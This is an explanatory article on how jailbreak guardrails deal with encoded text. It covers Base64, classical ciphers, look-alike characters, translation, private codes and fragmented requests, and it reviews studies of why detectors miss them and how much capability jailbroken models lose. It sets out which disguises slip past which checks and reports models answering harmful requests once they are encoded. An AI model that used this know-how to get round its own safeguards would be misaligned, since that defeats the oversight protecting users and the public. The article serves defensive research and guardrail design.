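# Jailbreak Detection and Encoded Text: How Guardrails Handle Base64, Ciphers and Other Disguises

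## Guardrails, jailbreaks and encoded text

A guardrail is a set of checks that a company puts around a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) to keep harmful requests from reaching the model and harmful answers from reaching the user. Each check is a detector that scores text, or the activity inside the model, and flags whatever scores too high. Some users try to evade these checks by disguising their words. They may use Base64 (an old format for writing computer data in ordinary letters and digits), a cipher, odd characters, or a private code they set up with the model earlier in the chat. The disguise works when the model can interpret it and the detector can't. This happens largely because developers train the two differently.

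### Tokens, training and refusal

A language model handles text as tokens, short chunks that are often a whole common word but sometimes a few letters or a single character. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) writes this as P(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tᵢ), the probability of token i + 1 given the i tokens before it. The system picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. A page of text takes several hundred of these rounds, so a detector can step in before the answer is finished.

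A model trained only to predict text may continue a request for dangerous instructions much as it would continue a recipe, so developers train it further to give a short refusal instead. In instruction tuning, they show it requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and the training pushes it towards the ones they preferred. Some developers also add hostile prompts to the training material, though Yang and colleagues note that this may miss kinds of attack nobody has seen yet.

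Yang and colleagues call such training an internal defence and a guardrail an external one. Their interest in guardrails is practical, since two of them work at Transurban, a toll-road operator that runs a customer-service assistant on a language model. A firm that builds on someone else's closed model can't retrain it, and retraining is expensive even for a firm that can. A guardrail doesn't require changing the protected model, the one that answers the user. This is true even of a detector that uses the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), because the detector reads them without changing them.

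### One prompt through a guarded system

Take a harmless question: "Why does vinegar fizz when it touches baking soda?"

The system may first clean the text, for example by stripping out invisible characters. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists changes to the input among possible defences, such as paraphrasing a prompt or splitting it into different tokens, and warns that they can be expensive or make the model perform worse. The system can also leave the prompt alone and clean only the copy that the detector reads. A decoding layer, which turns disguised text back into plain text before the check, can work this way. Many systems skip cleaning, and it would not change the vinegar question anyway.

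The input check comes next. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic built to guard its Claude models. The detector is a language model that Anthropic trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and restricted subjects. High-school chemistry is permitted, but purifying restricted chemicals is not, so the vinegar question should get a low score and go through. If it had scored high, the system could have stopped there and saved the computation of running the main model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, points out this advantage of early checks.

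The protected model now answers that the acid reacts with the bicarbonate and gives off carbon dioxide. It could also have refused, regardless of the input check's result.

The output check runs while the model writes. In the system of Sharma and colleagues, the detector estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once that score passes a set level. The user can start reading at once, but the system can't withdraw text it has already shown. The software that acts on the detector's flags also matters. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version for cash rewards, and a software error let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the detector had flagged an answer. One report looked like a complete break of the system until Anthropic traced it to that error.

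If no check raises a flag, the user gets the explanation about carbon dioxide. If one does, the system may replace the answer with a stock apology or cut it short. A flag can also lead to a closer check instead of a block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic design in which a detector that needs little computing power screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a stronger one, which decides. In one version, roughly a tenth of traffic went to the second detector, far more than any company could realistically refuse. The checks also add computing overhead, which Sharma and colleagues put at 23.7% for their improved system.

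### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. NIST's definition adds that the attacker is the system's main user, typing into it directly. With a guardrail in place, Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the protected model produces harmful content. A disguised prompt therefore fails if it gets past every detector but the model returns nonsense, or if the model decodes it perfectly and then declines.

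Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a single prompting strategy that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the "vast majority" of questions in a domain and draws out highly detailed and specific information. The bar is this high because someone without training in chemistry can't tell a right answer from a wrong one and needs help at many separate steps, so one lucky answer is of little use to them. An attack that works every time effectively gives them a model with no safeguards.

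"Vast majority" is imprecise, and Cunningham and colleagues restated the definition a year later with only "a majority", which would include noticeably weaker attacks. In practice, testers use a fixed list of questions. Sharma and colleagues gave their invited attackers ten, and Cunningham and colleagues used eight. In both cases, an answer passed if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and a strategy counted as universal if it got a passing answer to every question.

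Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, though many people use the two terms loosely. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to finish every summary with a limerick. The attacker is whoever wrote the page, and the attack works because the system joins untrusted text to trusted instructions and the model reads both. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, and uses *direct* prompt injection for cases where the user types instructions that compete with those of the application's designer. The direct kind overlaps with jailbreaking, which causes confusion, so "prompt injection" on its own is best kept for instructions hidden in material the model reads. Jailbreakers and prompt injectors can both use encoded text, but a jailbreaker sees each reply and can try again.

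### Encoding, cipher, encryption, obfuscation

Writers often use these four words interchangeably. The first three differ in what a reader needs to undo the disguise.

An encoding needs only a public rule. Examples include Morse code, Base64 and ASCII, the table that gives each English letter and punctuation mark a number. In *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, the internet standard for Base64, Josefsson (2006) explains that people use such formats to store or transfer data in systems that accept only plain ASCII text. Base64 hides a password from a casual glance but provides no "computational confidentiality". Josefsson mentions users who revealed their passwords by posting a record of a network exchange to illustrate an unrelated fault, because they thought the encoded passwords were protected.

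A cipher needs a rule, such as "move each letter along the alphabet", and a key, which in this case is how far to move it. The *cipher* entry in the dictionary of SNIA, a data-storage trade body, describes the key as controlling how the cipher rearranges or replaces the text. In *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, Shirey (2007) advises writers not to say "code" when they mean "cipher". The advice is useful here because "code" can also mean a computer program or a list of agreed substitute words, and users hide requests in both.

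Strictly, applying any cipher is encryption. But one of the definitions collected under NIST's *encryption* entry includes a purpose, to keep anyone except the intended recipient from reading the data, and it makes sense to reserve the word for ciphers that have a serious chance of doing so. The protected model can't read strongly encrypted text either, unless it has the key and a way to apply it. That may be why the disguises NIST lists in its section on jailbreaks are all easy to reverse: Base64, Morse code, Pig Latin, and ROT13, which moves every letter thirteen places. ROT13 is a cipher, but its key is public, so a detector can treat it as an encoding.

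Obfuscation covers any disguise, including encodings, ciphers, synonyms, riddles, and requests broken into scattered pieces. Some of these disguises have no fixed rule to reverse. Cunningham and colleagues found disguised answers that made no sense to a reader who hadn't seen the prompt. Encoding evasion is a narrower term for a reversible change in the form of a request or answer that makes a detector miss it.

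Under ASCII, a computer stores the text "Hi!" as three bytes: 72, 105 and 33. Each byte is a number from 0 to 255 and takes eight binary digits. Base64 joins the 24 digits, splits them into groups of six, and looks up each group's value in a table of 64 characters, where 0 is A, 25 is Z, 26 is a, and so on.

```
text       H         i         !
bytes      72        105       33
in eights  01001000  01101001  00100001

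in sixes   010010  000110  100100  100001
numbers    18      6       36      33
Base64     S       G       k       h
```

So "Hi!" becomes "SGkh". Anyone can reverse the steps, and the only drawback is added length, since every three bytes become four characters. The letter "i" is split between two characters, with half of its binary digits in the "G" and half in the "k". The output therefore depends on each letter's position. Adding a single space before "Hi!" changes the Base64 to "IEhpIQ==", where the equals signs pad the incomplete last group. A filter that searches for a known string would need to check for each of these versions.

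A Caesar shift is one of the simplest ciphers. It moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a key of three, "Hi!" becomes "Kl!". Word lengths and punctuation stay the same, and every "i" in a longer message would become an "l". A reader without the key can try all 25 possible shifts in a few minutes.

### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each exchange a score, and the system flags any exchange that scores above a set threshold. If two harmful exchanges score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.7 catches one harmful exchange and flags no harmless ones. Lowering it to 0.3 catches both harmful exchanges but also flags a harmless one. No threshold gets all four right, so moving it only changes which mistakes the system makes.

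The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards being tested and obtain a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues also measure the share of attempts that the guardrail lets through, whatever the model does next. The two rates can differ widely when the model itself refuses many requests, so a paper that reports only the second may make the whole system look weaker than it is.

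Companies want a very low false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless exchanges that a detector flags. In their early experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that a detector would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in Anthropic's live traffic. The older system of Sharma and colleagues had increased the share of traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. These rates cover all traffic, which may include a few real attacks, but they can't be far from the false-positive rate if attacks are rare. The likelihood that a flagged exchange is a real attack also depends on how rare attacks are.

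AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of harmful exchanges caught against the share of harmless ones flagged at each threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly picked harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example with four exchanges, the harmful exchange scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless exchange, so the AUROC is 0.75.

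AUROC is useful for comparing detectors but a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy one. If 1% of harmless exchanges score above every harmful exchange and the other 99% score below them all, the AUROC is 0.99, which looks excellent. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about the level Cunningham and colleagues were aiming for, the detector would catch no attacks.

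## Why encoded text can pass a detector

A disguised request gets a harmful answer from a guarded system only if the detector can't decode it, the protected model can, and the answer passes the output check. When an attempt fails, what the user sees depends on which condition wasn't met.

### The three conditions

Suppose a company has forbidden its assistant to discuss baking soda, and a user sends a question about it in Base64. If the input detector can read Base64, or the system decodes the prompt before the check, the encoding doesn't hide the topic and the system blocks the question.

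If the detector misses the question but the protected model can't read Base64 either, the user gets a puzzled reply or an answer to some other question. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) saw this in *Jailbroken* with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of the two OpenAI models they tested, which resisted Base64 simply because it couldn't read it. They sent it 32 harmful prompts in bare Base64 and labeled every reply "unclear", their category for replies that showed no grasp of the prompt or strayed from its subject.

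If the model reads the question and replies in plain English, the output check gets an ordinary paragraph about baking soda and stops it. Attackers therefore often ask for a disguised answer too, so the model has to write in the disguise as well as read it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a detector that sees only the answer can still catch many disguised answers, including those in Base64, because they make sense without the prompt. Answers that rely on substitutions set up in the prompt are harder to catch, and developers built exchange classifiers, which judge an answer together with its prompt, partly for those.

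The protected model may also read the request and refuse. GPT-4 could read Base64 in 2023, and when Wei and colleagues sent it the same 32 prompts in Base64 and asked for Base64 back, it refused 66% and answered 34%, compared with 3% answered when the prompts were in plain English. Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time, answered 38% in Base64 and 0% in plain English.

### Mismatched generalization

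A model that refuses a request in English may answer the same request in Base64. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization and attribute it to the different amounts of text used in the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous variety of text and picks up Base64, Morse code and much else along the way. Safety training uses far fewer examples, and probably very few of them contain Base64. As a result, the model can follow instructions in encoded text but may not refuse harmful ones.

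"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" distinguishes mismatched generalization, where a model can understand an input such as Base64 text but its safety training doesn't cover it, from competing objectives, where a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. A single attack can use both, and the most successful ones in the paper's tests did.

Some of Wei and colleagues' results fit the explanation well. When they encoded only the request, or asked only for an encoded answer, the two models answered between 0% and 16% of the prompts, far less than with both encoded. They infer that the part of the answer a model has already written affects whether it goes on to refuse. If so, safety training can take effect when either the request or the answer is in plain text, because plain text is familiar from that training. The samples are small, though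 (each of the 32 prompts counts for about 3%), and nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic could check what the safety training had contained. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect.

Other researchers soon found the same pattern with ciphers. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* that GPT-4 at the time often failed to refuse ciphered requests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no valid answers in three of the four English ciphers they tried.

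*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates this explanation and adds that safety training tends to fit too closely to the patterns in its data. It proposes that a model may resist several attack techniques individually but fail when they are combined, because the combination is less like anything in the training.

A larger model doesn't solve this by itself. Wei and colleagues argued that scaling could make the problem worse, since safety training has to cover each new skill. For example, GPT-4 couldn't follow ROT13 reliably, but they suggested that a successor might. Developers can add known encodings to the safety training, which should help with those, but it is less clear how they would cover a code that a user invents later. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) reports that newer frontier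 models can learn a cipher from the conversation alone, and that their safeguards weaken or fail when they communicate in it.

### Detectors weaker than the model they guard

Many detectors are language models too, so they can have the same mismatch. A small one may never have learned to read Base64. A larger one may be able to decode it and still give a harmful request a low score, because its developers taught it to recognize harm mainly in plain English. Training on more encoded examples should help the larger detector, but it may teach the small one only that Base64 is suspicious. That is useful, but it will also get innocent users flagged.

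Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call "safety-capability parity". They point out that a filter unable to decode Base64 can't recognize a harmful request or answer written in it.

Running a detector as powerful as the model it guards takes a lot of computation, because the detector has to run on a great many exchanges. The older Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues examined guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 with two smaller models. Its input detector was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, from the company's line of small models, and its output detector was smaller still. A later design guarded Claude Opus 4, using Haiku 4.5 as the stronger detector and a model about a third of that size as the other.

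Models differ measurably in which ciphers they can read. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in the Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, examined transcripts of Claude models answering disguised science questions. Opus 4.5 could decode at least four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. A detector built on Haiku 4.5 has had further training, but that training would have to make up for a large gap in decoding ability.

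Detectors seem to catch encoded text to some extent. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, on the detector Anthropic was using, and most got almost nothing past it. A detector has an easier job than the model it protects. It doesn't have to answer the question, and it may not have to decode the text if the text's appearance or the surrounding instructions show that someone is trying to hide something. Cunningham and colleagues mention that Anthropic trains its input detectors to block ciphers.

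People also encode text for innocent reasons. Programmers paste Base64 into chatbots when they are fixing software, and other users want help with a puzzle. A company that can tolerate only about one false alarm in a thousand exchanges therefore can't block everything its detector fails to read. The detector has to tell harmful encoded text from harmless encoded text, which may require understanding the content. There is a formal argument about whether a detector with less computing power than the protected model could ever do this for every possible disguise.

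### What a disguise costs the attacker

A model may also misread a few words of an encoded question, or decode it correctly but then reason badly because decoding takes so much of its effort. The resulting drop in answer quality is called capability loss, and it can make a successful jailbreak nearly useless.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Both attacks break up the request and have the model disguise its answer. The model could reason before choosing an answer. It got 74.2% of the questions right with no disguise, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

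These drops are larger than they look, because each question has four options and a model that guessed would score about 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. Anyone who relied on such a model for instructions they couldn't check couldn't tell which third, or which half, of its answers to trust.

Researchers had already found that jailbreaks could seem more effective than they were. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. Most of the answers they got had little content or were incoherent. The original test had counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success.

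Souly and colleagues wanted a score that took account of both willingness and ability:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 if the model declines and 0 if it doesn't, and the other two terms are ratings from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that complies but contains nothing useful.

Souly and colleagues then tested 37 jailbreaks in two situations where a model's willingness to answer couldn't affect the result. In one, they applied the jailbreaks to 313 forbidden prompts and gave those to Dolphin, which would have answered anyway because its developers had trained it to drop its safety training. In the other, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in ordinary models also tended to produce worse answers. The researchers thought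 unusual encodings did particular damage, but this was an impression from reading the answers, and they didn't measure it separately.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the loss a name and a formula:

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

B is the model's accuracy before anyone makes it refuse the subject, and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%. Marking answers to harmful questions takes an expert, so the researchers made models treat harmless questions as forbidden. They instructed or further trained some models to refuse school mathematics or biology. For others, they reworded sums so they seemed to be about bombs or drugs, which triggered the models' existing safeguards. They could then get past the refusals and mark the answers against a key.

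Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while the worst reduced accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%. The largest losses came from methods in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, which can lose details of the problem. These results are only weak evidence about ciphers, because none of the eight attacks used one. The closest thing to an encoding was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili.

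### Why the spread matters

The 17-point difference between the two attacks on Opus 4 is a bad sign for defenders. In its plain-language account of the work, Anthropic calls such variation concerning because attackers can probably find strategies that preserve more of the model's ability. Attackers can discard any disguise that makes the model much less capable, so an average loss of ability gives defenders little protection.

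This argument is plausible but incomplete. The attacker needs a disguise that is easy for the protected model to read and hard for the detector, but the disguises that are easy for the model may be exactly those that detectors have also learned to read. The results of Zhu and colleagues suggest this is the case for ciphers. The few ciphers that often got past Anthropic's detector were elaborate. They got between 52% and 92% of exchanges past it, but using them reduced the protected model's accuracy by roughly a third. Even those rates may overstate how well the ciphers worked, since the test counted every exchange that the detector didn't block, and some of the answers may have been too garbled to block.

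Attacks that don't use a cipher can avoid this trade-off. Zhu and colleagues also tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that leaves the question in plain words. It got 92–100% of exchanges past the detector and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. So a defender can't assume that an attack that gets past the detector will ruin the answers, even if elaborate ciphers still make them somewhat less accurate.

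### Whether stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that, for most attacks, the jailbreak tax (the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken) stayed about as high in the larger models. The largest has about fifty times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest.

A year later, Zhu and colleagues found a clear decline across Claude models. They used five sets of biology and general science questions and, for each attack, reported the best result from ten ways of asking, as a persistent attacker might. Averaged over all five sets, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6, with its thinking effort at maximum, lost 7.7%. On GPQA Diamond alone the results were:

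| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average under 28 jailbreaks | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 27% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

Extra thinking made more difference than moving from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Better decoding seems to explain much of the trend. In the transcripts, decoding the text successfully was strongly correlated with answering the questions successfully (r = 0.793, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The stronger models had little difficulty with Base64 and Morse code, but a few more complicated ciphers remained hard for all of them.

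The two studies may contradict each other less than they seem. Rewriting caused the largest losses in the older study, and even a better model can't recover details that a rewrite has removed, though it can learn to undo a cipher. The Claude models are also much more capable than Llama 3.1. The newer result is the better guide for encoded text.

The 7.7% average loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking probably understates how much ciphers reduce performance. Nine of the 28 jailbreaks weren't ciphers, and most of those did little harm to any model above Haiku, which pulls the average down. One set of questions, about the steps of cloning DNA, also went against the trend. On that set, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a larger proportional loss than Opus 4.5's. Without that set, its average loss is only about 3.5%, so the 7.7% figure doesn't describe either the easy cases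 or the hard one very well.

Jailbreaks seem to reduce performance more on questions that need more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology set that mostly tests recall. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they had only five sets to compare. They also cite 2025 work by Guo, Sleight and Roger, who found that models could translate a cipher accurately and still reason poorly in it. Losses also grew with the number of tokens that a jailbreak added to the prompt.

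A jailbroken model's remaining capability matters more to a defender than the percentage it lost. Under the average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking still scored higher on all five sets of questions than Sonnet 4.5 did on the undisguised versions. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on capability loss when arguing that a model is safe enough to release. That seems right, even though they tested only Claude models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

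Longer tasks may be a partial exception. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training work as a research agent, which searches the web and hands out subtasks to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by 40% on average. ROT13, the cipher that GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow, reduced them by 1.7%, while Morse code reduced them by 60.7%. The agents also slipped back into plain text, which an ordinary detector could read, in between about a quarter and three-quarters of their turns, depending on the cipher.

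## The kinds of encoding used

ROT13 and Morse code are about equally easy for a person to undo, but Morse code lowered the research agents' scores far more. Sorting disguises by what they change is more useful than sorting them by how hard they are for a model, because a ranking by difficulty would go out of date with every new model. A disguise can change the bytes, the letters, the language, the medium, or only the way the request is divided up. What it changes largely determines what trace it leaves, and so which detector can find it.

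### Standard encodings

An encoding such as Base64 changes how a computer writes the bytes of a text. Hexadecimal represents each byte as two characters, chosen from the digits and the letters a to f, and binary represents it as eight digits, each a one or a zero.

```
plain text    brew the tea
Base64        YnJldyB0aGUgdGVh
hexadecimal   62 72 65 77 20 74 68 65 20 74 65 61
binary        01100010 01110010 01100101 01110111 ...
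```

Anyone can reverse all three without a key. Hexadecimal is easier to search than Base64 because a letter always becomes the same pair of characters. The "e" is 65 each time it occurs above, while in Base64 its encoding depends on its position. A filter could search directly for the hexadecimal version of a forbidden phrase, as long as it also checked for capitals, which have different codes.

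Text encoded in Base64, hexadecimal or binary is recognizable by its restricted set of symbols and unusual length. Hexadecimal doubles the length of a text even without spaces, and binary makes it eight times as long. Short strings are harder to recognize. The word "cake" is valid Base64, although it decodes to three meaningless bytes, so a system can't assume that every string that fits the format is a hidden message.

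A decoding layer in front of the detector suits this kind of encoding best, since the rules are public and few. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, recommends that input and output filters be able to interpret common encodings such as Base64 and ROT13.

### Classical ciphers

Ciphers work on letters instead of bytes. They either replace the letters or move them around:

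```
shift by three           euhz wkh whd
mirrored alphabet        yivd gsv gvz
reversal                 aet eht werb
two-row transposition    beteerwhta
```

The mirrored alphabet swaps a with z, b with y, and so on. The transposition writes the letters alternately on two rows, then copies out the top row followed by the bottom one.

A reversal is as easy to undo as a shift. A substitution cipher that uses a freely scrambled alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, too many to try one by one, but codebreakers can use letter frequencies instead. The most common letter in a long encrypted English message probably stands for "e", and they can work out the other letters from there. In principle, about thirty letters of ciphertext are enough to identify the message. "Brew the tea" has ten, so nobody could be sure of it from the ciphertext alone.

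Substitution makes rare letters common, so a filter can detect it by counting letters. Transposition only reorders the letters, which leaves the counts unchanged, so a filter would have to check which letters appear next to each other.

The protected model also needs the key. Unless the cipher is well known, the user usually has to explain it in the prompt, and a detector that reads the whole prompt can flag that explanation without decoding the message. The input detector is therefore the best component for catching unfamiliar ciphers, and a decoding layer can handle the well-known ones. If the model can work out the key by itself, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) may do better, because the activations reflect how the model has interpreted the text.

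Pig Latin, which is on NIST's list of disguises, uses a public rule that may not be perfectly reversible. It moves a word's opening consonant to the end and adds "ay", so "tea" becomes "eatay". In versions that add just "ay" to words beginning with a vowel, "eat" also becomes "eatay".

### Disguised characters

Some disguises leave the words recognizable to a person and change only the characters that a computer stores:

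```
leetspeak               br3w th3 t34
dots between letters    b.r.e.w t.h.e t.e.a
vowels removed          brw th t
Cyrillic "e" and "a"    brеw thе tеа
```

The last line looks normal, but a search for "tea" won't match it. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, gives the Latin "e" the number 101 and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it 1077. The substitution can also split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, which may confuse a small detector more than it confuses the protected model.

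Invisible characters have a similar effect. A zero-width space between two letters splits a word for the computer without changing how it looks on the screen. Unicode also has invisible counterparts to the ASCII characters, so an ordinary-looking sentence can contain a second message. Such hidden messages are mostly a concern for prompt injection, because in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the text doesn't need to be hidden from them.

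Reversing these encodings doesn't require a key, but it often involves guesswork. A "1" might stand for "i", "l" or the number one, and "tea", "toe" and "tie" all become "t" when their vowels are removed. A language model can often use the context to choose the right reading, which a lookup table can't do.

Disguises that alter individual characters leave traces that are easy to find, such as two alphabets in one word, digits among the letters, or characters that take up no space. A cleaning step before the input detector can replace look-alike characters and delete invisible ones. Persian spelling uses one zero-width character and many emoji depend on another, so deleting them can damage ordinary text. This is a reason to clean only the copy of the text that the detector reads.

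### Another language or script

Translation and transliteration are easy to confuse. Translating "tea" into Russian gives "чай". Transliterating it into Cyrillic can give "теа", which copies the spelling, or "ти", which copies the sound. A transliteration that follows a fixed table of letters is practically a substitution cipher whose key is public. A translation replaces the words and often the grammar, and anyone who speaks the language can recover the meaning but perhaps not the original wording.

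Ordinary software can identify most languages from a sentence or two, but the choice of language is almost no evidence of intent, since people write in their own languages for ordinary reasons. An input or output detector trained in that language is best placed to catch jailbreaks. If there isn't one, the system can translate the text before checking it.

Suitable training data is hard to get, even for widely spoken languages. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) knew of no Italian collection of multi-turn jailbreak conversations labeled by technique, so they made one for *Guarding the Guardrails*.

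### Pictures, private codes, fragments and coded answers

A user can put the message in an image or a sound recording, or draw its letters with punctuation marks. A person can still read or hear the message, but a detector that accepts only text cannot process the image or recording, and it receives the drawn letters only as punctuation. The sign of the first disguise is an attachment, and the sign of the second is long lines of symbols. Timm and colleagues say that filters should also read text extracted from other media, so the natural place for a check is an input detector that either processes images and sound itself or receives a transcript.

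In a private code, the user and the model agree that certain words or symbols will stand for others. Nobody can reverse the code without this key, and no decoding layer can include the key in advance. If the two sides agree on the code during the conversation, a detector must read the whole conversation, not just the latest message, to have the same key as the model.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training a private copy further on their own examples. A customer could use those examples to teach the model a code, and later chats would then contain coded text with no explanation. The company could still look for evidence of the code in the training file and in the model's activations, since the model has to make some sense of the code to answer. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) focuses on the activations. It describes how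 to build a dataset for the problem, called CIFR, and how to train probes as a defense.

A request can be split into fragments without disguising any of the words. Each piece may be plain English and harmless on its own, and the harm appears only when the model joins them. Anyone who has all the pieces can also join them. The signs of splitting are the instructions for joining the pieces and, if the pieces arrive in separate messages, messages that make little sense alone. For this reason, Timm and colleagues recommend that filters consider the conversation history. An output detector also has a good chance of catching the attack, because the answer may be in plain language even if the full request never appeared that way.

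The answer may also use coded wording, with innocent terms in place of the ones that matter. The user can decode it because they know what was agreed, but to someone who hasn't seen the prompt it can look like normal or slightly odd prose, and it may contain no other sign of the code. An exchange classifier is the natural check here. Timm and colleagues also recommend monitoring the model's reasoning, the working notes that many models write before they answer. A company can read these notes even when its users can't, and they may contain in plain words what the answer disguises.

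### Two published classifications

*Guarding the Guardrails* sorts jailbreaks by how they work. It has seven families, including role play and persuasion, and one of the seven is "Encoding & Obfuscation". This covers techniques that distort the surface of a request to get it past a filter, and it has six subclasses:

| Subclass | What the user changes | Could a fixed rule undo it? |
|---|---|---|
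| Surface obfuscation | Spelling and individual characters | Often |
| Token splitting | Punctuation or spaces inside words | Usually |
| Linguistic encoding | Language, alphabet, emoji, or a format such as Base64 | For Base64, yes; for a language, no |
| Semantic rewriting | Synonyms, word order, or the whole phrasing | No |
| Lexical techniques | Adds short phrases that tend to trigger bad behavior | Nothing to undo |
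| Embedded prompting | Puts the request inside code, structured data, a file or a picture | Sometimes |

Only the first three have much to do with encoding in the narrow sense. Lexical techniques differ because they can leave the request itself readable. Giarrusso and colleagues put fragments in a different family, "Cognitive Overload & Attention Misalignment", on the theory that they work by diverting the model's attention. Their classification omits codes taught by fine-tuning, since it covers only what a user can do with prompts. There is also little agreement on names. The researchers match their encoding family to what earlier classifications called orthographic techniques, obfuscation and character-level encoding.

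The researchers tested the scheme on 1,364 conversations from a classroom exercise at Sapienza University of Rome, where 48 master's students had two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Most of the conversations were in Italian, and 185 of the attacks succeeded. The researchers labeled each conversation with every technique it contained. Encoding and obfuscation appeared in 139 conversations, of which 13 succeeded (9.4%), the lowest rate of the seven families. The highest was 17.2%, for "data poisoning", which here means feeding the model misleading examples or gradually escalating requests. Of the 110 conversations that used no technique, 7 succeeded (6.4%).

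This is only weak evidence that encodings don't work. A model of that size may be unable to read many of them, as GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read Base64. The gap between 9.4% and 6.4% is also too small to mean much with these samples. It's unclear how many of the 13 successes involved a real disguise. The paper credits 12 successes to lexical techniques used alone. It may have counted them in this family or under a separate heading for automatic attacks, which also has 12 successes.

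The classification seemed to help a detector. The researchers gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks, covering all the families, and asked whether the user was attempting one. It recognized 60 of them. With the classification added to its instructions, it recognized 71, catching 13 it had missed before and missing 2 it had caught. The test included no harmless conversations, so the longer instructions may also have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation. It was much worse at naming the techniques. On average, it identified 22% of the families that the human annotators had marked, and 26% when given the classification.

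FAR.AI sorts techniques by the part they play in an attack. Its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, published in the report by Timm and colleagues, defines a set of common attacks that any leading model should be able to resist. The set is built from 67 techniques:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can work alone
- 21 augmentations, such as giving the model a persona or appealing to a false authority
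- 17 transforms, which change the form of the text or move it to another medium
- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the model's first reply

The report includes encodings among its 17 transforms but doesn't list the transforms individually, so the exact number of encodings is unclear. It names three (ROT13, Base64 and look-alike letters) and puts translation and the conversion of text into images in the same group. If those last two account for at least one transform each, there are between 3 and 15 encodings. Counting every change of form as an encoding gives 17, about a quarter of the total.

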